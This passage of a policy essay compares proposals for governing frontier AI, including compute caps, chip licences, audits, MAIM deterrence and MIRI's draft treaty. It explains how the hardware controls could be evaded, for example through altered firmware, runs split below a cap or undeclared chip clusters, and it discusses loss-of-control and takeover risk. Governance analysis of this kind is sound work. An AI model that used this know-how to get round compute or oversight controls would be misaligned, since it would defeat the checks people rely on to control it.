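The two plans can treat the same model very differently. A narrow protein model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP needs a training licence under *A Narrow Path*, while Aguirre asks only for a report and perhaps a safety case before release. An autonomous, general, expert-level agent trained with 10^24 FLOP needs the highest level of approval under Aguirre's plan. Under *A Narrow Path* it needs no training licence, and the regulator would have to rely on its list of banned behaviours. Aguirre's plan matches the rules to the danger more closely, but it requires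 a developer to know a model's tier before training starts, when capabilities are hard to predict.

### Permission beforehand, payment afterwards

Both plans place duties on developers, but a licence lets an official refuse a project before it starts. Liability leaves that decision to the developer, so it reduces risk only as far as the expectation of paying for harm changes what the developer decides.

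Aguirre would justify strict liability by classifying building or operating a system strong in all three respects as "abnormally dangerous", the category in which American law puts explosives and wild animals. He thinks ordinary fault-based claims would fail because nobody fully understands how these systems work, many firms contribute to each one, and a fine imposed after years in court means little to a very rich company. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also halt projects that endanger the public, which would make liability law work more like licensing.

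Besides the exceptions for weak, narrow, passive or controllable systems, a developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system's computation was below a threshold. That threshold would be at least ten times lower than the caps, so no higher than 10^26 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s. An agency or an accredited auditor would have to approve the claim. These rules give developers a reason to keep good records and to design systems that lack one of the three properties.

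Liability can deter a company from a dangerous project, but the deterrent is limited by how much the company can lose. Suppose a project would earn a company $5 billion and carries a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so a company that had to cover it all would abandon the project. But a company worth $100 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is only $1 billion and the project looks profitable again. The gap between expected damage and expected payment widens as the possible harm grows, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no court left to hear the case. Personal liability strengthens the deterrent somewhat, since executives fear prison even when the company's losses are capped.

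Aguirre proposes liability largely because it is quick. Legislators could clarify the law at once, without detailed technical standards, whereas the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. As regulators catch up, developers would escape strict liability by obeying their rules. *A Narrow Path* has no comparable stopgap and depends on a working regulator from the start.

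### Numbers that age

Aguirre raises the most damaging objection to his own caps. He cites research on image recognition in which the computation needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable AI, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2030 could do what took 10^27 FLOP in 2025, because 2.5^5 is about 98. To block the same capabilities, the ban would then have to start at 10^25 FLOP, which is the proposed threshold for reporting.

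Over the 20 years that *A Narrow Path* is meant to last, the improvement would be about 90-million-fold, and a single H100 could match a training run at the original 10^27 limit in about three hours. The trend may well slow before then, but a fixed limit still couldn't last close to 20 years, and one lowered to keep pace would eventually apply to ordinary computers.

The objection also applies in the shorter term. By 2025 companies were getting better results by having trained models compute for longer on each question, which a threshold based only on training does not account for. Aguirre's cap on running speed covers part of this gap, and he also counts the computation used to produce an answer toward the model's total. In any case, the training cap left little room for growth. It exceeded the training compute of any existing model when he proposed it, but by one estimate the largest runs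 had reached 5 × 10^26 FLOP by the end of the year.

Both plans let an authority change the compute limits, ControlAI's through its Safety Board and Aguirre's through the international agency. *A Narrow Path* also has behavioural bans that don't depend on computation, and its ban on AI that improves AI might slow the trend. Aguirre argues that the caps would gain valuable time, but concedes that governments may eventually have to regulate by risk or capability alone. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds on similarly modest grounds, as an imperfect trigger for closer scrutiny but one of the best now available. That argument supports reporting thresholds, where a mistake creates some paperwork, better than it supports prohibitions, where the number has to be right.

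The Carnegie Endowment essay suggests a trigger that would go out of date more slowly. Rules would apply to any company whose total annual spending on AI research, or on computation, exceeds a set amount. A company that learned to train the same model with a tenth of the computation would still be covered if its spending stayed above that amount, but a small newcomer with an efficient method would not be.

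### Who gains from licences

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) opposed licensing before either plan existed, in response to an earlier proposal. It argues that people who hold the full version of a powerful model have far more power than those who can use it only through a restricted service. Licensing would leave the full versions with a few established companies, which would then know more than everyone else, including the governments meant to regulate them. If AI becomes as powerful as supporters of licensing expect, that imbalance could destroy the society the rules were intended to protect.

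ControlAI's brief doesn't address this argument, though automatic approval would spare most application builders much of the cost. Aguirre answers it in part, saying that his computation limits would bind only a handful of large companies and, because they work through hardware, would leave room for public or decentralised AI projects intended to spread power more widely. He also observes that AI companies say they favour reasonable regulation but oppose almost every bill, such as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. That suggests the companies don't expect to profit from such rules, although they could be wrong.

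The objection is strongest for models between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, where large firms can most easily afford audits and safety cases. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be even worse off, because Aguirre gives them no exemption and would have regulators assume that users will remove any safeguards they can. Above 10^27 FLOP the effect reverses, because the prohibition restricts the richest companies most. *A Narrow Path* would then replace them with a single international developer, which raises the concern of who would control that institution.

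Aguirre's chips also worry critics of government power. He admits that, within a country, his scheme looks much like nationalising computation. But he argues that the government would see only how much computing takes place, with no direct access to data or models, and that this is safer than a merger between the state and the leading AI companies.

Aguirre says he would also endorse *A Narrow Path*, but thinks it needs even more political will than his own plan.

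### From licences to a ban: Miotti's 2026 essay

Miotti's public argument had become simpler by 2026. He presented it that February in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *The Case for a Global Ban on Superintelligence (with Andrea Miotti)* (2026).

On 24 June the magazine *Persuasion* published *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay by Miotti, the founder and chief executive of ControlAI. Miotti (2026) asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries towards an international ban.

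The essay was partly a reaction to that spring's events. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and the Trump administration had responded with export controls and voluntary reviews before release. Miotti considers both measures far too weak for systems that could overpower a country's security forces. He thinks research on making AI do what people want wouldn't be enough either, because even if one scientist solved the problem, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without the solution.

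Each country in the agreement would make sure that nobody developed superintelligence on its territory. If outsiders tried to develop it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. For verification, Miotti points to the small number of companies that make advanced chips and to the size of the data centres. The Federation of American Scientists tracked one of these data centres in the United Arab Emirates using freely available satellite images.

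Chips and facilities therefore remain as things to monitor, but the essay omits the three licences, the numerical limits and the international developer. It is an opinion piece of a few pages, so the omissions don't show that ControlAI has dropped these measures. But readers are now asked to support a ban on superintelligence itself, with no stated limit on the computation that might produce it.

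Unlike a FLOP limit, a ban of that kind can't go out of date. But data-centre inspectors need to know which training runs to stop before they can see whether the result is superintelligent, so anyone drafting the treaty would have to put a threshold or an approval procedure back in. Miotti also warns that within a few years the necessary resources could shrink until monitoring becomes impossible, and gives this as a reason to act quickly.

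## 2025: plans that rely on hardware controls, audits or deterrence

The licence plans of 2024 and early 2025 spread their rules across chips, data centres, training runs and companies, but three other plans from 2025 each rely mainly on one mechanism. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the means of halting training into the chips. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten recommend a treaty under which a pause depends on what auditors find in a particular model. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to hold back because rivals could sabotage a project that went too far, and they propose no agreed limit on training.

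### Chips that stop when nobody renews their licence

Al Ramiah and colleagues call their design a Compute Pause Button. They worry about harms ranging from disinformation and cyberattacks to a permanent loss of human control. They cite a forecast that leading laboratories could pass dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. They propose regulating computation largely because tests for known dangers would miss unknown ones.

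The offline licence is the part that works most like a button. It resembles the renewable permission in Aguirre's plan. Once a chip has used up its allowance of computation, its firmware shuts it down or slows it severely until a national regulator or treaty body renews the licence. The licence can arrive on a physical storage device, so the scheme works even in data centres without an internet connection. Renewal could be automatic in normal times. To pause training, the regulator or treaty body stops renewing licences, either for everyone or only for certain owners, such as one whose chips have turned up in a prohibited country. Intel already sells server processors with features that it can activate later through firmware.

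How quickly this stops a training run depends on the size of the allowance, for which Al Ramiah and colleagues give no figure. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, as in the earlier examples, an H100 performs about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. Suppose the authority decides on a pause just after it has renewed the licences of a 10,000-chip cluster for a week. The cluster can still perform

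10,000 chips × 7 days × 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

A cluster of 100,000 chips could perform ten times as much computation, enough to complete several runs of 10^25 FLOP after the order to stop. Its licences would have to last little more than a day to keep that computation below 10^25 FLOP. Short licences make a pause faster, but a late renewal then interrupts lawful work.

It is unclear whether the plan would prohibit training runs above 10^25 or only subject them to closer scrutiny. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention the figure only as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger such scrutiny. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote the plan, and Barten later listed it as a strict limit above which training is prohibited. That limit would have blocked runs one-fiftieth the size of the largest in 2025.

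Either way, the ceiling on computation would have to fall as training methods improve. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel use a broad set of capability tests to decide when to lower it. The panel could do so if a new model matched the previous best with less computation. It would keep a large safety margin because such tests are still imprecise.

### Quick controls and strong controls

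Al Ramiah and colleagues describe three technical controls besides the offline licence. The table gives their assessment of each, based partly on other researchers' estimates.

| Control | Effect | Research time | Resistance to tampering | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licence in firmware | Chip stops or slows when its allowance runs out | Within a year | Low | Forged licences or altered firmware |
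| Limits on connections between chips | Chips can't work together as one large cluster | Under a year | Medium | Training spread over separate clusters |
| FLOP cap in a sealed module | Chip stops before a run passes the limit | Several years | High | One large run split into small ones |
| Model locking | Finished weights stay encrypted outside approved chips | One to five years | High | The developer can still misuse the model in-house |

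The hardware controls that could be ready soonest are the easiest to defeat. A pause within the next year or two would therefore depend on firmware that a well-funded laboratory or a government might alter, and inspectors would have to compensate for that weakness.

The sealed module, the more ambitious design, would put the AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a small supervising processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. When the chip passes an intermediate result to another chip, the supervising processor attaches a receipt recording how much computation went into it. Anyone holding the final weights could then trace the receipts back to the random numbers that training started from and add up the total computation. Without a record linking the chips, a developer could split a large run into pieces that are each below the cap.

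Limits on the connections between chips rely on the need for chips to exchange data constantly while training a large model. A regulator could require data centres to use slow cables, or to keep groups of chips physically apart, without waiting for new hardware. But in early 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind showed that developers can train a model of comparable quality across distant groups of chips with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede that this undermines the measure, and recommend connection limits only alongside controls on total computation.

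These controls work only on chips that have them, so the plan also includes a registry that would give every high-performance chip a cryptographic identifier and record its declared use. Customs officers would seize unregistered chips. To stop anyone from making chips in secret, an international body would track chipmaking equipment and materials, from lithography machines to specialised gases. Cloud companies would refuse large amounts of computing to customers they hadn't verified.

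Production quotas and export controls would work more slowly, by limiting how much computing power accumulates in places where the licences might fail. Neither would stop a run already under way on chips the developer owns. Governments would set the quotas by dividing a global ceiling on chip output among their manufacturers, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets yearly quotas for controlled drugs. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one and Scher and colleagues' draft include production caps.

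Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to income tax. Licences and caps work like an employer withholding tax before paying a worker, while chip records and inspections work like an audit that looks for tax the withholding missed.

### What the review of earlier treaties found

A hardware pause applies to every training run above the limit, even those that would produce a harmless model. Scholefield and her co-authors wanted the decision to pause to depend on the model. They based their treaty on a review of proposals published since 2023.

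Most of those proposals apply above a certain amount of training computation, and most set that threshold lower than legislators have. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify the models that need extra oversight. President Biden's executive order required reports above 10^26, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would initially have used the same threshold. The compute cap treaty would start regulating at 10^21. TAISC, the 2023 blueprint that Miotti cited, uses 10^23, Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24, and the campaign group PauseAI proposes 10^25. Some proposals add higher thresholds. Under TAISC, only a joint international laboratory could develop models above 10^23 FLOP, and nobody could train one above 2.5 × 10^25.

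The proposals differ more on what a developer must prove once a model is over the threshold. Miotti and Wasil think developers should supply positive evidence that a system is safe, as other high-risk industries do, though they admit that nobody can yet explain how these systems reach their conclusions. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to prove that a model is dangerous. He points out that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably can't help anyone build a bioweapon, but one that can answer them isn't necessarily dangerous. He therefore wants tests whose results would persuade a sceptical politician, such as a randomised trial of whether a model makes non-experts more capable of such work. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

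Scholefield and colleagues also found disagreement over whether to seek a treaty at all. Some researchers expect rivalry between the United States and China to prevent one for years and would rather build on voluntary standards and existing institutions.

### A pause that depends on an audit

The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend uses a computation threshold only to select models for examination. They leave the number to national AI safety institutes, such as the British one, which would also decide how to count the computation and revise the threshold. The rules would ideally cover military as well as civilian models. The treaty has no exemption for an international laboratory, so it avoids the main objection to MAGIC.

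A model above the threshold would go through three kinds of audit. An AI safety institute or another public body would test the model at intervals during development and again at the end. Its testers would have more access than ordinary users, and might inspect the weights or train the model further to find out what it could do if misused. Accredited private firms could carry out the other two audits, which would check the developer's security against theft and its management of risk, including whether staff take safety seriously. Nuclear inspectors already assess safety culture by reading documents and interviewing employees.

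If an institute determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, the state would have to make sure that development paused. Institutes could also require a safety case showing that the risk stays below a stated figure. The American nuclear regulator, for example, aims for a less than 1 in 10,000 chance per year of damage to a reactor's core.

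Scholefield and colleagues, though, give two inconsistent rules for when a model should be paused. They write that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. But they also make the pause follow from a finding that the model does pose such a risk, which the institute would have to establish. When the tests are inconclusive, as the science of evaluation suggests they often will be, the first rule would stop the model and the second would let it continue. Treaty drafters would have to choose between the rules, and their choice could affect more models than the exact threshold.

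It also matters which institute makes the finding. The deepest tests require access to trade secrets and often security clearance, so an institute may be able to carry them out only on models built in its own country, and the others would have to accept its results. The American and British institutes had jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2024, but the two countries are close allies. China had no official institute when Scholefield and colleagues wrote, although five Chinese organisations between them did similar work. Under the treaty, the United States and China would in practice each have to trust a body in the other country to stop that country's companies.

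The hardware rules are meant to reveal models that nobody has submitted for audit. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computation each one uses, so an authority could notice a developer crossing the threshold. Chip sellers and buyers would report transactions, which officials could compare with customs and financial records. States would look for undeclared data centres using remote sensing and data on electricity use, and inspectors could make routine visits or demand access to a suspicious site. Scholefield and colleagues suggest having an international body carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

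### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that states would restrain themselves in this way. *Superintelligence Strategy*, which they published in March 2025, argues that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into a permanent geopolitical advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later restated this argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. If the rival lost control of its system, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate the others. A threatened state would therefore have reason to attack the project first, and might secretly sabotage training runs or even physically damage a data centre. Knowing this, each state would avoid an open bid for superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

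The rules on chips and model weights are aimed at terrorists and rogue states. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers from supplying these groups, and laboratories would protect their weights from theft. These rules support the deterrent, which works best among a few governments with a lot to lose, because a group that obtained a stolen model might have no data centre worth attacking.

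To make the standoff less likely to end in war, states would tell each other in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let each other see some of what happens there. The plan covers facilities in order to reassure rivals, and it does not have inspectors check training limits.

The main criticism of MAIM is about when a state should act. Under the usual conditions for deterrence, which MIRI applies in *Refining MAIM*, a state must communicate a clear red line and credibly commit to punishing anyone who crosses it. MIRI considers MAIM's red lines unclear and hard to monitor. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford makes a similar point by comparing MAIM with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation follows it, whereas progress towards superintelligence has no such moment and sabotage has to come before the dangerous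 system is finished.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on whether rivals can see each other's progress well enough, and the Modern War Institute at West Point questions whether a great power would recognise the critical threshold in time. Suppose a state assesses 100 foreign AI projects, two of which are close to superintelligence. If its intelligence services correctly flag 90% of the dangerous projects and wrongly flag 10% of the harmless ones, they would raise about two correct alarms and ten false ones. A state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, but waiting for certainty might mean acting too late.

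MIRI also doubts that the threat would be credible, and expects each side's view of what it could gain or lose to shift unpredictably. A government that believed it was months from a decisive advantage might accept the loss of a data centre, or bet that its rival would not risk war by bombing one.

Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics of MAIM in September 2025. They argued that powerful states will be tempted to sabotage threatening projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the right stabilising measures can turn that temptation into deterrence. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes that states would leave each other's laboratories alone without MAIM. It is less convincing on whether a state would recognise the right moment to act. More openness about data centres would help, but governments that let rivals see enough to judge a training run would already have accepted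 much of the inspection a treaty requires.

### What each plan leaves out

The Pause Button covers developers in the least detail. Customer checks would cover a company's identity and the purpose of its project, but the plan has no rules on how the company must test a model or respond to a dangerous result. Al Ramiah and colleagues present this as deliberate. They argue that existing policy focuses on how people use AI and neglects the infrastructure behind it, and they don't trust evaluations to catch unfamiliar dangers. The plan also does little to find hidden data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten find no policy in it for that purpose, and it mentions satellite and energy monitoring only as a possible addition. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on political will and on technical safeguards that may not mature in time.

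The chip rules are the weak part of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Devices that track chips or report on their activity are "contingent on further research", and Scholefield and colleagues rank them as the least feasible of four kinds of verification, behind inspections, remote sensing, and customs and financial intelligence. They call for more work on such devices, and Barten later co-wrote *How to Catch a GPU*. The Existential Risk Observatory, where he and Scholefield worked on the treaty, also says that the treaty does not cover the geopolitical danger of a superintelligence that obeys its owner. It describes MAIM as interesting work on that problem and says it may address the problem later.

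*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes no agreed limit on training runs, and developers would mainly have to keep models and research secure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the hazardous abilities that are meant to trigger it. They also expect a treaty without verification to fail, since each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

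## The MIRI draft agreement of 2025, article by article

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025. It has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasoning and historical precedents behind them, and is written for governments that expect each other to cheat. The agreement would halt progress in general-purpose AI, for decades if necessary, while letting people keep using existing models. The drafters mainly want to prevent an AI with goals its makers never intended from killing or permanently disempowering humanity. They think a halt would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and the danger of war, so a government could support it without sharing their main fear. They describe the numbers in the draft as best guesses.

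### A definition that nobody can safely test

Article II defines superintelligence as any AI with cognitive abilities so far above human level that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Officials could hardly test a real system against that definition, and a positive result might come too late to act on. The draft therefore adds a presumption that a developer who breaks the training limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence.

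Suppose a drug company secretly trains a chemistry model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the limit. The run would be presumed to be an attempt to build superintelligence, and it would be no defence that the company never wanted a general-purpose system. Its accusers would need to show only the size of the run and that nobody had approved it. Under Article XII, an attempt to build superintelligence can justify sanctions and even military action.

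Article I also bars states from permitting activities that "materially advance toward" superintelligence. The drafters chose this wording to cover accidents. They contrast it with the international ban on blinding laser weapons, which applies to lasers specifically designed to blind people and so wouldn't stop someone from making a blinding laser unintentionally.

The draft defines AI very broadly. Scher and colleagues adapted the definition from an American whistleblower bill and concede that it may need narrowing to exclude obviously safe programs such as spellcheckers. They didn't want to limit it to machine learning, because researchers could then race towards superintelligence by some other method.

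### Training runs

Article IV prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for those above 10^22. The compute cap treaty of 2023 counted only 32-bit operations. Article IV closes this gap by requiring developers to count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 10^24 8-bit operations therefore counts as 10^24, although it is equivalent to only half as many 16-bit operations.

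The limit on post-training, which covers any further training of a model that existed before the agreement, is lower, at 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. The drafters think governments can't stop people from using these models but can stop people from making large changes to them.

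A developer who wants to train a model using between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must submit all the training code and data, along with an estimate of the total computation. Staff of the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's technical agency, examine the data under supervision, with a log of what they look at. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then each approve the run in writing, and either can demand changes. They may not take any data away. During training, the Technical Body can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

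Medium-sized training runs may use only methods on a list of permitted techniques. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the list would contain methods that existed before the agreement took effect. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the training code, that would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. Inspecting these runs therefore also helps check compliance with the research ban, although it cannot detect methods used only on hidden chips or in runs too small to report.

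The Technical Body could use exceptions, such as the one for medical technology, to permit a supervised training run above 10^24 FLOP or to presume approval for a type of run in the middle band. The United States or China could veto any exception.

MIRI had no reliable way to derive its limits on training computation. Developers use scaling laws to predict how a model's error at predicting text will fall as they add computation, but that error doesn't directly show how well the model will do tasks such as AI research. The predictions also depend on training methods and data staying the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI calls its limits a gamble that nobody could build superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP and the methods available when the agreement begins. It is also betting that secret research won't make 10^22 FLOP enough. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a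 cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake.

A training run at the upper limit of 10^24 FLOP would cost about a million dollars. Some strong models of 2025 used a little more computation than that. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. MIRI set the limit on the assumption that the agreement would start one or two years later. If training became three times as efficient each year, a 10^24 FLOP run would by then match a 2025 run of 3 to 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would permit new models roughly as capable as those two. MIRI adds that recent progress appears to be much faster than threefold a year, in which case the permitted models would be even more capable.

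### Moving chips into declared facilities

Under Article V, each state must put every "covered chip cluster" in a facility that it has declared to the Technical Body. A cluster is covered if its computing speed exceeds that of 16 H100s or its memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if they work together on a task. An owner therefore can't avoid the rule by dividing a room full of servers into groups of 16 chips. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would be covered even if they weren't connected.

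Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares this with the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Very few individuals own this much hardware.

States have 120 days to find and consolidate these clusters, the same deadline as for the first chip register. Inspectors must be able to reach the sites easily, for instance within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, and a state may not spread its chips across more sites than inspectors can cover. Broken chips stay on the register until officials certify their destruction, since otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrap.

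Chips could remain privately owned. A large data centre would usually stay where it is and be monitored, while the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a larger site and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. The US government could requisition chips under its power to take private property for public use, but would have to pay compensation.

Scher and colleagues argue against tracking only new chips, which some plans propose on the grounds that these will soon outnumber the old. They say the danger depends on how many chips are unmonitored, regardless of their share of the world's total. They also doubt that a voluntary register would satisfy anyone, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

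### Why the cluster limit is 16 chips

The drafters chose the cluster limit and the training limits together. The table, based on their figures, assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilisation, as in the earlier examples. Its last column gives the date by which they expect authorities to have found clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
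|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

With a limit of 100 chips, someone could complete a prohibited training run on undeclared hardware in four months. With the limit at 16, it takes two years, which the drafters consider impractical. A limit of one chip would be safer, but authorities would have to search for hardware that fits in an ordinary desktop computer. The drafters say the limit might need to come down to eight chips. MIRI admits that even clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

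The lower limit on post-training fits less well. An undeclared cluster of 16 chips can perform 10^23 FLOP in 73 days, so its owner could illegally retrain an older model in that time. Limited memory would make this difficult with the largest models. But retraining a downloaded model may be an easier way to cheat than training one from scratch, because it builds on the computation already used to train the model.

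The dates in the table also conflict with Article V, which requires states to consolidate every covered cluster within 120 days. The table allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips. Most chips are in large data centres, so the authorities would control the great majority early on. Still, a state searching in good faith could be in breach for more than a year and a half. The drafters mention a staged deadline as an alternative but worry that it would give states more time to hide chips.

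### Controlling new chips

Article VI extends monitoring to chip production. Inspectors would follow AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to installation in a declared facility. They would also monitor production of the chips' high-bandwidth memory. A factory whose output can't be tracked would have to stop making AI chips until tracking is possible.

Officials would normally approve sales of AI chips between parties to the agreement. Sales of the machines that make chips would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can keep producing them for much longer. A particular concern in the draft is that a country could join, build a chip industry and then leave. Non-parties would normally get neither chips nor machines.

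Non-parties would also need permission to buy other advanced chips, which Article II defines as those made with 28-nanometre or finer technology. Most phones and laptops contain such chips, so the restriction could affect a country's whole economy. The drafters describe access to AI chips as an incentive to join. Non-parties could still rent monitored chips over the internet, but members could cut off this access too.

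The United States and China could cap the number of AI chips the world produces each year. The cap would allow modest growth and the replacement of worn-out chips, but would prevent a country from stockpiling chips for breakout.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China would be unlikely to accept Taiwan as a party to the agreement. The MIRI draft cites Taiwan's relationship to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan isn't a party to that treaty, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

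### Checking what the chips do

Once the chips are in declared facilities, Article VII requires continuous checks on their use. Inspectors might watch the site in person or through tamper-proof cameras, measure its power use and network traffic, or repeat some of the work the operator has declared. If they can't establish that the chips are being used lawfully, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors must keep confirming that they are off. This gives the owner a reason to make inspection easy.

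The Technical Body could also restrict how the chips operate. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would let a data centre answer users' questions but make it hard to train a new model there. Better methods of training across distant sites weaken this control, as advocates of the Compute Pause Button found. The MIRI draft therefore restricts research into such methods.

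Military and intelligence sites would also have to accept verification, but possibly with more automated equipment and less access for foreigners. This would make it easier for the two main powers to join, but would also give each a reason to suspect the other's most secretive facilities. The drafters recognise that other countries may find the different treatment unfair.

The hardest part is monitoring the use of finished models. A model that can do AI research could help its owner discover better training methods without any large training run. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models didn't seem capable enough for this to matter much. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading companies, which weakens that judgement. Scher and colleagues warned that once models were capable enough, governments would have to control their use as well as their training, with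 more invasive measures. An agreement that began now would need those measures from the start, but the draft leaves most of them to be worked out.

### Why the draft restricts research

Other plans use safety cases, audits and liability to make developers responsible for what their models can do. The MIRI draft has little of this. The Technical Body can test models from approved runs, but mainly to find out whether the limits need changing. The draft instead restricts research that would make models more capable, to stop those trained within the limits on computation from becoming dangerous.

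Their argument is based on the threefold yearly fall in the computation needed for a given capability, which Ho and colleagues estimated. To keep the same control over what people can build, authorities would have to divide the cluster limit by three each year as well. After n years, the limit of 16 chips would become

16 ÷ 3^n H100-equivalents

The limit would fall to about five H100 chips after one year, less than one after three, a fifth of one after four and less than a tenth of one after five. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so a typical home computer is equivalent to between a tenth and a third of an H100. By the fourth or fifth year, the authorities would therefore have to monitor ordinary home computers. MIRI doubts that this is possible and considers it morally undesirable in any case.

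Sudden advances are a further danger because they could leave the authorities less time to lower the limits than steady improvement would. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. If researchers found a way to build AI with far less computation than current methods need, limits on chips would offer little protection.

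Article VIII restricts research that would greatly improve the training of general-purpose AI or sharply reduce the computation it needs. It also covers better AI chips, better ways of manufacturing them, and methods of training outside monitored facilities. More efficient chips are included because they use less electricity, which makes a data centre easier to hide. Officials would classify each restricted topic as either controlled, meaning that researchers may work on it under supervision, or prohibited. For a prohibited topic, the ban extends to funding, teaching and publishing. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, remains unrestricted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

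American law has imposed similar limits before. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has no connection to the government. The courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

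### Verification through people

Research may leave no trace that a satellite could detect, so Articles IX and X rely on the people who do it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They based this on the 2,708 contributors named in announcements and reports for six well-known models, and allowed for companies that don't publish such lists. Only hundreds of people may be essential to building the most advanced models. Much larger groups have some relevant knowledge, including about 70,000 people who attend the top AI conferences and millions with basic technical skills.

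Each country would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, explains the rules to them and punishes violations. It would also run a secure channel for people to report forbidden discoveries they make by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in each other's countries, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The draft also suggests paying researchers to do other work. An international centre did this for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War, to give them less reason to sell their expertise.

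Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum for themselves and their families. Companies could not enforce confidentiality agreements against them. The MIRI draft agreement expects this to work partly because people in a secret project may be afraid of what they are building.

These methods seem well suited to stopping a large organisation, where many people know about the work and any of them might talk. They are much weaker against a handful of researchers testing a new idea on ordinary computers, as the draft acknowledges. The draft also allows an official from a researcher's own country to sit in on interviews, and the researcher may then say very little.

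Under Article X, a party that suspects a particular site can request a challenge inspection. If the Executive Council approves the request by consensus, the host country must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The mechanism would therefore work best in third countries, even though the two leading AI powers are the most likely to suspect each other.

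### A council of two

The Executive Council decides nearly everything by consensus, and each member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Scher and colleagues accept this because no agreement could work without both the United States and China, and they think a small council can act quickly. Other powerful states might negotiate seats later. States without a seat can suggest amendments, but these take effect once the Council agrees, without a vote of the full membership.

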